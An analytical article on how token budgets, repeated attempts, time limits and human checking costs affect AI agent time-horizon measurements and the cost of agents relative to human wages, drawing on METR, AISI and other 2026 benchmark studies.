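The 14-hour figure is probably imprecise. In May, the longest task in the suite took 12 hours, so unless AISI has since added longer ones, the horizon is longer than any task it tested. AISI used a penalised fit, which keeps the curve from taking extreme values when there are few failures to constrain it. This makes it possible to calculate a horizon, but the result depends partly on the penalty. AISI also calculated success rates for smaller budgets by applying token cutoffs, which, as with METR's curves, may understate how well agents would do if they had only a small budget from the start.

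A separate study also found that larger token budgets lengthen the horizon, which makes the direction of the effect much more certain than its size. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models on 291 cyber tasks with help from ten security professionals. GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026). On average, each doubling of the budget lengthened the horizon by about 69%. AISI's frontier figures imply about 57% per doubling, over a wider range of budgets and at a different success rate.

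In both cases the horizon grew more slowly than the budget. In the worked example, too, four times as many tokens lengthened the fitted horizon by only about 80%, because the agent also fails at long tasks for reasons that more tokens can't fix.

### Why METR found less

METR's curve for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, by contrast, showed only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens per run, on mostly software tasks. The cyber results are no reason to think that METR's published horizons were several times too short, because METR set its budgets to reach the plateau, while AISI deliberately set its budget far below it. A comparison that starts from 2.5 million tokens will show a larger effect than one that starts from 16 or 32 million.

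The type of task probably matters as well. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, agents' success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. About 8% of the tasks could be solved only with 10 to 50 million tokens. Older models improved less than newer ones at the largest budgets. Citing METR's results, AISI warned that the pattern might not hold for all software tasks.

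A steady gain per doubling of the token budget quickly becomes expensive. If each doubling adds three percentage points to the success rate, a 15-point gain takes five doublings, or 32 times as many tokens. An evaluator measuring the most an agent can do has to pay for those tokens, but someone who wants to use the agent may prefer to stop much earlier.

### Long attacks on simulated networks

For tasks longer than a day, the best evidence on token budgets comes from AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must get through in many steps. One of these ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per human hour. Under the 2.5-million-token limit AISI used for its puzzles, every model would have failed, and no one could have told from that result which models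 came close.

AISI reported in May that, with up to 100 million tokens, a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 runs.

More tokens did not help every model. In the data that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, three of the five models tested on The Last Ones were still making progress at 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview had levelled off after completing most of the steps. Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off much earlier in the task, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. With a larger budget, it would have tried more things without getting much further into the network.

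The institute has since built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one with stronger defences and no planted way in. The two GPT-6 models, tested with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never solved it.

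## What do repeated attempts and time limits change?

Giving an agent several attempts at each task raises its score only on tasks where its results vary, and part of the gain disappears if nobody can tell which attempt worked. A time limit acts like a token budget whose size depends on how fast the provider runs the model. Several groups measured these effects in 2026, and some of the differences in score were as large as those between rival models.

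### Counting several attempts at one task

METR runs each task six times to estimate how often a single attempt succeeds. More runs make the estimate more precise but don't raise it. The added precision is useful because a score based on one run per task is noisy. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on a benchmark of software fixes and found that such a score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used.

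An evaluator can instead count a task as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds, a measure known as pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

An agent that solves a task half the time has a 75% chance of at least one success in two attempts and a 98% chance in six.

Someone who wants to use an agent's work usually has to pick one attempt without knowing which is right. If an agent makes two independent attempts at a task, each with a 50% chance of success, picking one at random still gives a 50% chance. Using a perfect test to choose would raise it to 75%. Most practical ways of choosing fall between the two.

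### Why retries add less than the formula suggests

The formula applies to one task at a time, and evaluators go wrong when they put an average over many tasks into it. GPT-5, for example, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest. Suppose it solves the tasks in the last group half the time. Its average success rate is then 50%, and the formula predicts 75% for two attempts. But a second attempt can help only with the last group, where it raises success from 50% to 75%:

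$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.75) \approx 58\%$$

| Attempts per task | Formula applied to the average | Calculated group by group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 6 | 98% | 66% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 67% |

The attempts aren't independent here, because a failed attempt is evidence that GPT-5 can't do the task. After one failure on a task picked at random, a second attempt has a one in six chance of success, rather than the one in two chance it would have if attempts were independent.

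Retries therefore also have a smaller effect on the horizon. For an agent with a two-hour horizon and *β* = 1, applying the formula to the average success rate at each length would give a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes with two attempts. If retries instead multiply the odds of success at every length by the factor from the group-by-group calculation, the horizon is 2 hours and 48 minutes with two attempts and at most 4 hours with any number of attempts.

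The 67% ceiling holds only if GPT-5 has no chance of solving the tasks it never solved. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that zero observed successes don't imply zero probability. An agent with a 5% chance of success at a task would fail six runs in a row 74% of the time, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 runs. The true ceiling may therefore be higher than 67%, but reaching it could take many attempts.

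More recent models also solve a large group of tasks almost every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58% of its attempts. If its chance of success had been 58% on every task, it would have succeeded in all 20 attempts on about one task in 50,000. The estimated share was 47% of tasks. Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved 94% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated share of tasks with 20 successes in a row was only 18%. Its results varied on most tasks, so it had much more to gain from retries than GPT-6 Astra.

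### Choosing an attempt without knowing which is right

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, showed that repeated attempts can produce correct answers that selection methods then fail to pick out. They had a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, attempt a set of mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But a majority vote will not select a correct answer that appears only a few times in 10,000 attempts. When they chose an answer by majority vote or with a second model that rated the attempts, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

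When software comes with tests, it is much easier to pick out a correct attempt. In the same study, an older DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt and 56% with 250, as judged by each project's tests.

Even good tests don't cover everything. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The agents could check most of their work on provided cases, but the final score came from hidden cases. Choosing whichever of eight runs did best on the provided cases raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random choice, about half of what a perfect choice would have added. On software tasks, this method achieved only a third of the possible gain, because one attempt in seven passed every provided case and then scored zero on the hidden ones.

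A horizon based on pass@k therefore describes what an agent can do for a user who has a reliable test of success. An attacker trying to break into a computer system often has one, since the attack either works or doesn't. A company asking for a new feature may not, and may have to read all eight versions to find one that works.

### Submitting again within a run

An agent can also try again without starting over. McFadyen and colleagues tested this with and without feedback on whether a submission was correct. The table shows how many percentage points later submissions added to the first submission's success rate.

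| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Feedback on whether each submission was correct made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On the exam, the models needed 12 or 13 submissions to achieve 90% of their total gain. On TerminalBench, agents reached the same point after 5 submissions with feedback and 14 without.

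Even the gains without feedback are partly due to generous scoring. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as solved if any of its submissions was correct, even if the agent later replaced it with a wrong one. Solve rates on most benchmarks were lower when they counted only the first or last submission. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, models tended to keep a correct answer.

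### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens to spend on a task could let the agent use them all in one run or split them across ten runs of 1 million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by reanalysing their existing runs, counting the ten short runs as a success if any of them solved the task. The percentages below are for the full budget on each benchmark, averaged across models.

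| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total tokens at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Splitting the budget into ten short runs helped most on the two benchmarks that consist of questions, where a model can give a complete answer in a few thousand tokens. On the other three, one long run did better until a tenth of the budget was enough to finish a task. The newest models gained least from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

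The comparison favours short runs because it leaves out the work a user would have to do to find the successful one among the ten. But it may also put them at a disadvantage, because the researchers made the short runs by cutting off long ones in the analysis, and an agent that knew it had only 1 million tokens might have worked differently.

Cole and colleagues avoided both problems with a randomised test. On five of their engineering tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol made either one run with the full time limit or two runs with half the limit each. Of the two shorter runs, only the one that did better on the provided cases counted. The single long run scored 5.7 points higher. A half-length run scored 9.7 points less than a full one on average, and choosing between two recovered only 4.0 of those points. Always choosing the run with the higher final score would still have left a gap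 of 3.4 points.

Earlier results were more mixed. Cole and colleagues report that the best way to divide an agent's hours on RE-Bench, METR's 2024 set of machine-learning research tasks, depended on the agent. Some agents scored highest with many half-hour attempts, and others with fewer two-hour attempts. The newer findings come from different tasks, but they fit the trend in McFadyen and colleagues' data, where later models get more out of a single long run. For the long tasks that determine a leading agent's horizon, giving each run a large budget, as METR does, is therefore probably a better use of tokens than splitting the same budget among many short attempts.

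### How a time limit becomes a token limit

TerminalBench's longest time limit is 3.3 hours. McFadyen and colleagues converted this to about 7.3 million tokens by checking how many tokens their own runs had used when the limit would have expired. The figure therefore applies only to those models at the speeds at which they ran.

Under a time limit, the number of steps an agent can complete depends on how fast the provider's hardware produces tokens. The imaginary agent from earlier writes 500 tokens per step, and its transcript grows by 2,000 tokens per step. Suppose its tools take 5 seconds per step and reading takes no time. At 50 tokens per second, each step takes 15 seconds, and the agent completes 240 steps in an hour. At 100 tokens per second, each step takes 10 seconds, and the same model completes 360 steps, or 50% more. Without summaries, it uses 58 million tokens in the slower hour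 and 130 million in the faster one, because the later steps reread a longer transcript.

Some researchers now report which service speed they paid for. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports using the "fast" service tier for its experiments with OpenAI's Codex on TerminalBench, and names the tier because the benchmark limits clock time. It doesn't measure how much the tier affected scores.

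A time limit can also create a false plateau. If an evaluator allows 30 million tokens per run but stops every run after an hour, a slow agent might use only 8 million. The curve of success against tokens will then be flat from 8 million onwards, even if more tokens would have helped. To rule out one source of this error, McFadyen and colleagues repeated every run in which a single model reply had reached their 90-minute limit. An evaluator who finds a plateau should check how many of the failed runs ended because of a time limit.

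### How much time and hardware limits shift scores

Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, repaired faulty tasks in TerminalBench and tested agents on the new version, 2.1. More than half of failed runs ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI scaffold to 68% in Claude Code.

They then gave some of the agents up to 32 times as long. At the standard limits, GPT-5.4 had scored about 20 points higher in the Codex scaffold than in Terminus-2, a simpler scaffold. The extra time closed that gap, and for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini it reduced a 30-point gap to 5. Most of Codex's apparent advantage therefore came from its speed. Few runs timed out at the longest limits, but the agents, especially the smaller open models, still left some tasks unsolved, so many of the runs that had timed out earlier were not close to succeeding.

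*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports a smaller overall effect on the earlier version of the benchmark, where removing the limits on time and memory raised success rates by 5 to 10 points. Most of the gain came from a handful of tasks, such as building the game Doom for a different type of processor. Agents kept running out of time on these tasks under the limits but solved them reliably once the limits were removed.

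Memory and processing power affect scores even when the time limit stays the same. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the same Claude model scored 6 points higher on TerminalBench with unlimited hardware resources than when strictly limited to the amounts each task specified. Up to about three times those amounts, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes, and the score hardly changed because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the agent could use previously impossible methods, such as installing large software libraries. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, increasing it fivefold raised the score by only 1.5 points.

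Anthropic noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because its models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, though it didn't measure the effect. If that is right, two evaluators using the same model, scaffold and time limit could get different scores by running their tests at different times of day.

The simplest solution is a time limit so long that it rarely matters. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours for every task, and its maintainers say that leading models now rarely or never run out of time. The exception they mention is Claude Sonnet 5, which sometimes reached the limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens over the whole benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. A long time limit removes most of the effect of serving speed, but agents still differ greatly in how much they spend.

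### When agents adjust to the limit

A time limit can affect an agent that never reaches it. Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours to design an electric aircraft, and changed nothing else. With eight hours, it scored 14.3 points higher, although 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. With four hours, it often stopped after about an hour. On a task of forecasting storm surges, the longer limit raised its score by 7.1 points. No run reached its limit in either case.

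This is another problem with using records of longer runs to estimate performance at smaller budgets. Cutting off the eight-hour aircraft runs after four hours would have left most of them intact, and so would have overestimated how well Opus 5.5 does when it knows it has only four hours. METR's reminders to submit can cause the opposite error. The experiment used time limits, but an agent that knows its token budget could adjust to it in the same way. Evaluators therefore need to run an agent with a small budget to find out how well it does with one.

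Agents also differ in how much of the allowed time they use, so the ranking of models can depend on the limit. Cole and colleagues tested six models at limits from 1/128 of the full time upwards. OpenAI's two models worked until time ran out, and each doubling of the limit added about 5 points to their scores. Anthropic's two models stopped on their own after a fairly constant share of the time allowed, and gained about 2 points per doubling at the shortest limits and about 10 at the longest. As a result, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time. The two were level at a quarter, and Fable 5.2 led by 10 points at the full limit.

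### When speed is part of the task

Agents' running times would be hard to interpret even if METR published them, because they include delays from slow servers and waits for tools, and some are short only because the agent gave up early. *AlphaDiana* (2026), which compares agent systems on reasoning problems, found no consistent relationship between longer running times and higher accuracy. Leaving speed out of the time horizon is reasonable as long as METR's own time limits are generous.

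Some tasks, however, continue while the model thinks. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) compares GPT-6.1 Sol with Jev, a faster decision model, on six types of computer game. When the game paused while the models were thinking, GPT-6.1 Sol did better in five of the six. When the game kept running, its average score was 1.5 out of 100, against 13.5 for Jev. *CoworkerBench* (2026) cites a similar result from another benchmark, Gaia2, in which one model's success rate on time-sensitive tasks rose from zero to 34.4% when its thinking no longer used up simulated time.

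A strict deadline can even reverse the benefit of a larger budget, and an agent's time horizon does not indicate when this will happen. In *JevSpawn* (2026), an agent playing the number puzzle 2048 scored 315 points when it could take 36 turns and 1,102 when it could take 108. When games that missed a 300-second deadline scored zero, 85% of the 108-turn games ran out of time, and their average score fell to 125.

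## What does an agent cost compared with a person doing the same task?

An agent's inference usually costs a small fraction of what a skilled person would be paid for the same task. The saving shrinks sharply, and sometimes disappears, when someone has to check the agent's work and redo what it got wrong.

The usual comparison is the cost ratio, which is the agent's inference cost on a task divided by the wage cost of a person doing it. If the earlier $7.20 run was on a task that takes an engineer two hours at $120 an hour, the cost ratio is $7.20/$240, or 3%. Both costs depend on choices that can change the ratio severalfold.

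### What goes into the agent's side

Evaluators usually estimate inference cost from token counts and list prices. *ShellBench* (2026), which tests combinations of models and scaffolds on everyday tasks, warns that its estimates leave out grading, infrastructure and any retries missing from the records, so they don't show what a provider would charge. The discount for cached input can affect an estimate even more. Without it, the cost ratio of the $7.20 run would be 22%.

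A list price may also be well above what the provider spends on running the model, or below it to win customers. The price is the right figure for a company deciding whether to use an agent, but it is a poor guide to how much computation the work takes, because a price cut lowers the cost ratio even if the agent uses exactly as many tokens.

Some tasks also need computation besides the model's own, such as training a neural network or running a physical simulation. In METR's original study, Kwa and colleagues used the equivalent of about 50,000 hours on an H100, a widely used AI chip, for inference, but only about 2,000 hours for experiments in the machine-learning tasks. Experiments could make up a large share of the cost for an agent that tests every idea with a long one. A person would have to run experiments too, so the comparison can safely leave out this cost on both sides only if the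 agent and the person run about as many.

### Whose wage, and whose hours

Kwa and colleagues set the wage at $143.61 an hour, the average salary of a Google engineer at grade L4 divided by 2,000 hours. Ord uses $120. In *Agent Economics*, Stakenborg (2026) uses $150, which includes benefits and overhead.

All three are wages for well-paid technical staff. *AlphaEval* (2026) covers a wider range of jobs, so it takes the official US wage for each occupation and adds 30% for benefits. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations, uses official median wages without benefits. Its average wage is about $54 an hour, which would raise the cost ratio of the $7.20 run from 3% to nearly 7%.

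The comparison can depend far more on whose hours are counted than on which wage is used. One of the fixes to METR's own code took a maintainer 5 minutes and an outside contractor 81 minutes. At $143.61 an hour, that is $12 of the maintainer's time or $194 of the contractor's. An agent that made the fix for $7.20 would cost 4% as much as the contractor but 60% as much as the maintainer. A company with experienced staff should therefore compare the agent with them, rather than with the outsiders whose times METR uses.

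### Measured costs, from 2025 to 2026

In METR's original data, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than 10% of what a person would have cost. Kwa and colleagues concluded that developers could spend much more on inference and still compete with human experts. In later METR data, typical successful runs on tasks near a model's time horizon cost around 3% of what a person would have cost.

Those figures leave out the cost of failed runs. If every run costs 10% of the human wage and half of them fail, each success costs 20%. The cost per success is often higher, because a failing agent tends to keep working until it reaches its limit.

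*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 77 long tasks, such as repairing scientific software, with three hours for each. For every model, between 83% and 99% of the spending went on tasks it never solved. GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $101 on a task it solved and $664 on one it didn't. Because each step rereads a longer transcript, the third hour accounted for 51% of all spending but only 21% of the solutions.

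Two other benchmarks report costs for demanding work. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) covers long tasks in AI research and development, and *PhysDesignBench* (2026) covers engineering design that depends on physics. The table gives the average inference cost per run of a single task, including failed runs. The PhysDesignBench figures are for tasks that involve reimplementing existing designs.

| Benchmark | Model | Cost per task |
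|---|---|---|
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra | $397 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | $68 |
| | Hunyuan hy4 | $4 |
| Beyond Final Scores | Claude Opus 4.7 | $90 |
| | GLM-5.2 | $33 |
| | GPT-5.5 | $17 |
| PhysDesignBench | GPT-6 Astra | $33 |
| | GPT-6.1 Sol | $5 |

The most expensive model was often only slightly better than a cheaper one. On PhysDesignBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.417, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.399 at a seventh of the cost. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Opus 4.7 scored 0.790 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.772. The reported costs in that paper are for a single run, but these scores are the best of three, so reaching them costs about $270 per task with Opus 4.7 and $50 with GPT-5.5.

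We can't calculate cost ratios from these figures unless we know how long people take on the same tasks, and Li and colleagues, for example, did not time anyone. GPT-6 Astra cost $838 per solved task, including the cost of failures, which would pay for 5.8 hours of an engineer's time at METR's wage. It would be cheaper than an engineer only if the tasks it solved take people longer than that on average. The $838 is probably too high, though, because Li and colleagues applied no discount for cached input.

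### The cost of one success

Counting the failures properly requires a measure of cost per success. Let *c* be the cost of a run, *v* the cost of checking its result, and *p* the chance that it succeeds. Every attempt costs *c* + *v*. With probability 1 − *p* it fails, and the user is back at the start, facing the same expected cost *E* again:

$$E = (c+v) + (1-p)E \quad\Rightarrow\quad E = \frac{c+v}{p}$$

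Erol, El and colleagues (2025) introduced the version without checking, *c*/*p*, in *Cost-of-Pass*. They compare it with the cost of hiring an expert, whom they assume to be right nearly every time, and choose the cheaper option for each problem. On problems from a mathematics competition for school students, the average cost was $15.33 when the choice was between an expert and the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Replacing Llama with OpenAI's o3-mini reduced the average to $2.03. They also found that a majority vote over several answers rarely improved results enough to justify the expense.

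Like the pass@k formula, this one assumes independent attempts and applies to one task at a time. If the agent can never do a task, the cost per success is infinite.

On short tasks, an agent's cost per success can be very low. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, each success on business tasks cost 12.7 cents with GPT-5.6 Sol and 47.5 cents with Claude Opus 5, including the cost of failed attempts. The ranking changes for a user who needs the agent to succeed every time. When total spending is divided by the number of tasks a model completed in all 20 attempts, GPT-5.4 is cheapest at $6.80 per task and GPT-5.6 Sol falls to third.

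### When a person redoes the failures

Most users would not keep trying forever. They would let the agent try once, check the result, and do the task themselves if it was wrong. If a person's time for the whole task costs *W*, the expected cost is

$$c + v + (1-p)W$$

This is less than *W* whenever

$$c + v < pW$$

The run and the check together must cost less than the wages the agent is expected to save. Rearranging the condition gives (*c* + *v*)/*p* < *W*. The left side is the expected cost of retrying until the agent succeeds, so retrying breaks even at the same point as a single attempt.

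For example, the $7.20 run might have a 50% chance of completing the $240 task. Checking the result takes the engineer half an hour, which costs $60.

| Item | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| One run | $7.20 |
| Checking | $60.00 |
| Redoing the task half the time | $120.00 |
| Total | $187.20 |

The agent saves $52.80, or 22%, which is less than the 97% implied by its cost ratio of 3%. Checking costs more than eight times as much as inference, so halving the time spent on it would save another $30, compared with $7.20 if inference were free. The agent has to succeed at least 28% of the time to be worth using, or 3% without the checking.

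Retrying until the agent succeeds would be cheaper still, at $134.40 on average, if attempts were independent. But if the chance of success after one failure is only one in six, as in the earlier GPT-5 example, another attempt costs $67.20 and is worth at most $40 to the user, so the engineer should take over after the first failure.

Very small jobs can fail the test even with a perfect agent. The maintainer's five-minute fix was worth $12. With a $7.20 run, two minutes of the maintainer's time spent checking would use up the $4.80 saved. METR's maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to score each run on this set of fixes, though they were quicker on the easier ones.

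### OpenAI's estimates for office work

Patwardhan and colleagues made this calculation for 220 tasks, including work by accountants, lawyers and nurses. Experts needed an average of 404 minutes per task, worth $361. Other experts compared the models' work with a human professional's without being told which was which. Their review took 109 minutes, worth $86. The table shows how many times cheaper each approach was than an expert working without AI.

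| Model | Preferred to the expert's work | Inference alone | One try, then the expert | Retrying until accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-4o had by far the lowest inference cost, yet using it made the work more expensive than having the expert do it alone. Review cost 24% of the expert's wage for the task, so a model had to produce acceptable work at least 24% of the time to break even, and GPT-4o did so only 12.5% of the time. GPT-5 cost about 76 cents per task, which was 474 times cheaper than the expert, but only 1.18 times cheaper after including the expert's time to review every output and redo the unacceptable ones.

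Newer models would do better than these old ones, but as long as an expert spends 109 minutes checking every result, even a free model that was always right could make the work only about four times cheaper. Bigger savings would require quicker or less frequent checks.

The estimates are biased against the models in some ways. They count work as a failure if the grader didn't prefer it to the expert's, even though graders most often described GPT-5's losing work as acceptable but weaker. They also include no cost for reviewing the human's work, which an employer would often do, and assume it never needs correcting. Reviewers would probably become faster with practice, and a user could write better instructions after the first failure.

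The most serious omission, the cost of catastrophic mistakes, instead makes GPT-5 look cheaper than it is. Graders rated about 3% of its failures, or a little under 2% of all its work, as catastrophic, for example because they insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis. If reviewers missed a third of these and each missed failure cost $10,000, the average loss would be about $61 per task, more than the $55 that GPT-5 saves with a single try. Experts make costly mistakes too, so a full comparison would need the rate of such mistakes for both.

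### If agents fail at a constant rate

Stakenborg used a simple model to ask how long a task can be before an agent becomes more expensive than a person. It rests on a hypothesis by Toby Ord that an agent has the same chance of failing in every hour's worth of a task, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every second. The success rate then halves with each additional horizon of length. It is 50% at one horizon, 25% at two and about 6% at four. For a task of *t* hours and an agent with a 50% horizon of *h* hours,

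$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

Suppose that the cost of a run and the wage cost both rise in proportion to the length of the task, and ignore checking for the moment. The cost per success, *c*/*p*, equals the wage cost *W* when 2^(*t*/*h*) = *W*/*c*. The break-even length is therefore

$$t^* = h\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{W}{c}\right)$$

At a cost ratio of 3%, the agent is cheaper on tasks of up to about five times its horizon. In Stakenborg's main example, the horizon is 5 hours, the agent costs $17.60 per hour of human work and the person costs $150. The formula gives a break-even length of 15.5 hours. Stakenborg's fuller version, which also includes longer transcripts and some checking, gives these costs:

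| Task length | Chance of success | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 57% | $195 | $600 |
| 8 hours | 33% | $597 | $1,200 |
| 16 hours | 11% | $3,286 | $2,400 |
| 40 hours | 0.4% | $243,000 | $6,000 |
| 80 hours | 0.002% | $124 million | $12,000 |

Stakenborg concludes that extending this range depends on reliability and that falling prices can do little. In the formula, doubling the horizon doubles the break-even length, whereas halving the price adds only one horizon to it. Large price cuts still have a substantial effect, since a 25-fold cut would extend the break-even length from 15.5 hours to nearly 39. Stakenborg also overstates the benefit of reliability, estimating that a 10-hour horizon would raise the break-even length to 40 to 60 hours. The formula gives 31 hours, and in its fuller version an agent would cost two and a half times as much as a person on a 40-hour task.

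The fuller version also includes the cost of only one check per task, although someone has to check every attempt to find the one that worked. Including a check for each attempt would raise the cost of the 8-hour task from $597 to $780.

The model's greatest weakness is its assumption about success rates on tasks far beyond the horizon. At five times the horizon, METR's logistic curve with *β* = 1 gives a 17% success rate, while the constant-failure model gives 3%. With the logistic curve and a cost ratio of 3%, the agent would be cheaper than a person on tasks up to 32 times its horizon, instead of five times. METR's data fit the logistic curve's slower decline somewhat better. A constant failure rate implies an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but METR measured a quarter to a sixth. This is only weak evidence about tasks many times longer than the horizon, where agents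 have few successes.

This disagreement matters much less when someone has to pay an expert to check every attempt, because the agent stops being worth using long before the two curves diverge widely. If checking costs a quarter of the person's wage for the task, as in the $240 example, the agent needs a 28% success rate to break even. Its success rate falls to that level on tasks 1.8 times as long as its 50% horizon under the constant-failure model, and 2.6 times as long under the logistic curve.

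Both calculations also assign no value to a failed attempt, though a person can often finish work that is mostly right, or divide a long task into parts and check each one. Stakenborg estimates that dividing a 24-hour task would reduce the agent's cost from 4.3 times a person's to between one and two times. The table implies a much larger saving. Six four-hour parts at $195 each would cost $1,170, about a third of the person's $3,600, and Stakenborg's allowance for passing work between the parts would add only $75. A bigger problem is that some work, such as designing the structure of a large program, is hard to divide.

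### Two large rewrites

Engineers using agents have finished projects far longer than the constant-failure model would allow for a single unaided run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the Rust programming language. The original had about 535,000 lines of code, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. At $150 an hour, 11 eight-hour days would come to about $13,000 in wages.

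GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). One engineer did most of the work with support from a team. The engineer said the AI bill was about $120,000 and estimated that the project would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

At $150 an hour, a team of five would cost $1.5 million for a one-year project, and the AI bill was about 8% of that. Adding nearly $90,000 for the lead engineer's own time brings the total to about 14%, and counting the rest of the team's time would raise it further. The saving depends heavily on how long the project would have taken without AI, which nobody tested.

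Rewrites suit agents unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should do, so automatic tests can check much of the work. Engineers are also more likely to publish accounts of successful rewrites than of ones they paid for and then abandoned.

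## Does an hour's worth of work cost more as horizons grow?

An hour's worth of work probably doesn't cost more as horizons grow, at least for models released up to early 2026. When an agent succeeds at a task near its time horizon, the run typically costs around 3% of a person's wages for the same task, and that share has not risen as horizons have lengthened. Toby Ord had earlier reached the opposite conclusion from another set of METR's data. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as the cost of a task.

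An hour's worth of work becomes more expensive only if the cost of a task at the horizon grows faster than the horizon. A commenter on *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, a post by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, suggested comparing how long each takes to double. If horizons double every four months and the cost of a task at the horizon doubles every three, then in a year the horizon grows eightfold and the cost sixteenfold, so the cost per hour of work doubles.

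### Why Ord suspected rising costs

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord describes asking people what was happening to costs. Some assumed that the total cost of a task stays the same as tasks get longer, which would make an hour's worth of work exponentially cheaper. Others thought the total was rising exponentially too. Most people, Ord included, had little idea whether an hour's worth of an agent's work cost cents or hundreds of dollars.

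Ord estimates that over the seven years of METR's chart, the number of parameters in a model (the adjustable numbers inside it) grew about 4,000-fold, and the number of tokens generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. If the computation per token had grown in proportion to model size, the computation per task would have grown 400 million-fold. Horizons grew about 4,000-fold, from GPT-2's two seconds to GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes. To keep the cost of an hour's worth of work constant, more efficient models and cheaper chips would together have had to cut costs about 100,000-fold. They may have done so, but this shouldn't be assumed.

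Ord first asked METR how much it had spent on each model, hoping to plot spending against release dates. He could not have answered his question with total spending, because METR's generous budgets often run far into the plateau. He instead used METR's GPT-5 chart, which shows the horizon each model would have had at every smaller spending cap.

### Reading an hourly cost off the chart

The chart has dollars per run on the horizontal axis and the time horizon on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. If a model reaches a horizon of *h* hours with a cap of *x* dollars, Ord's hourly cost is *r* = *x*/*h*. Taking logarithms gives

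$$\log h = \log x - \log r$$

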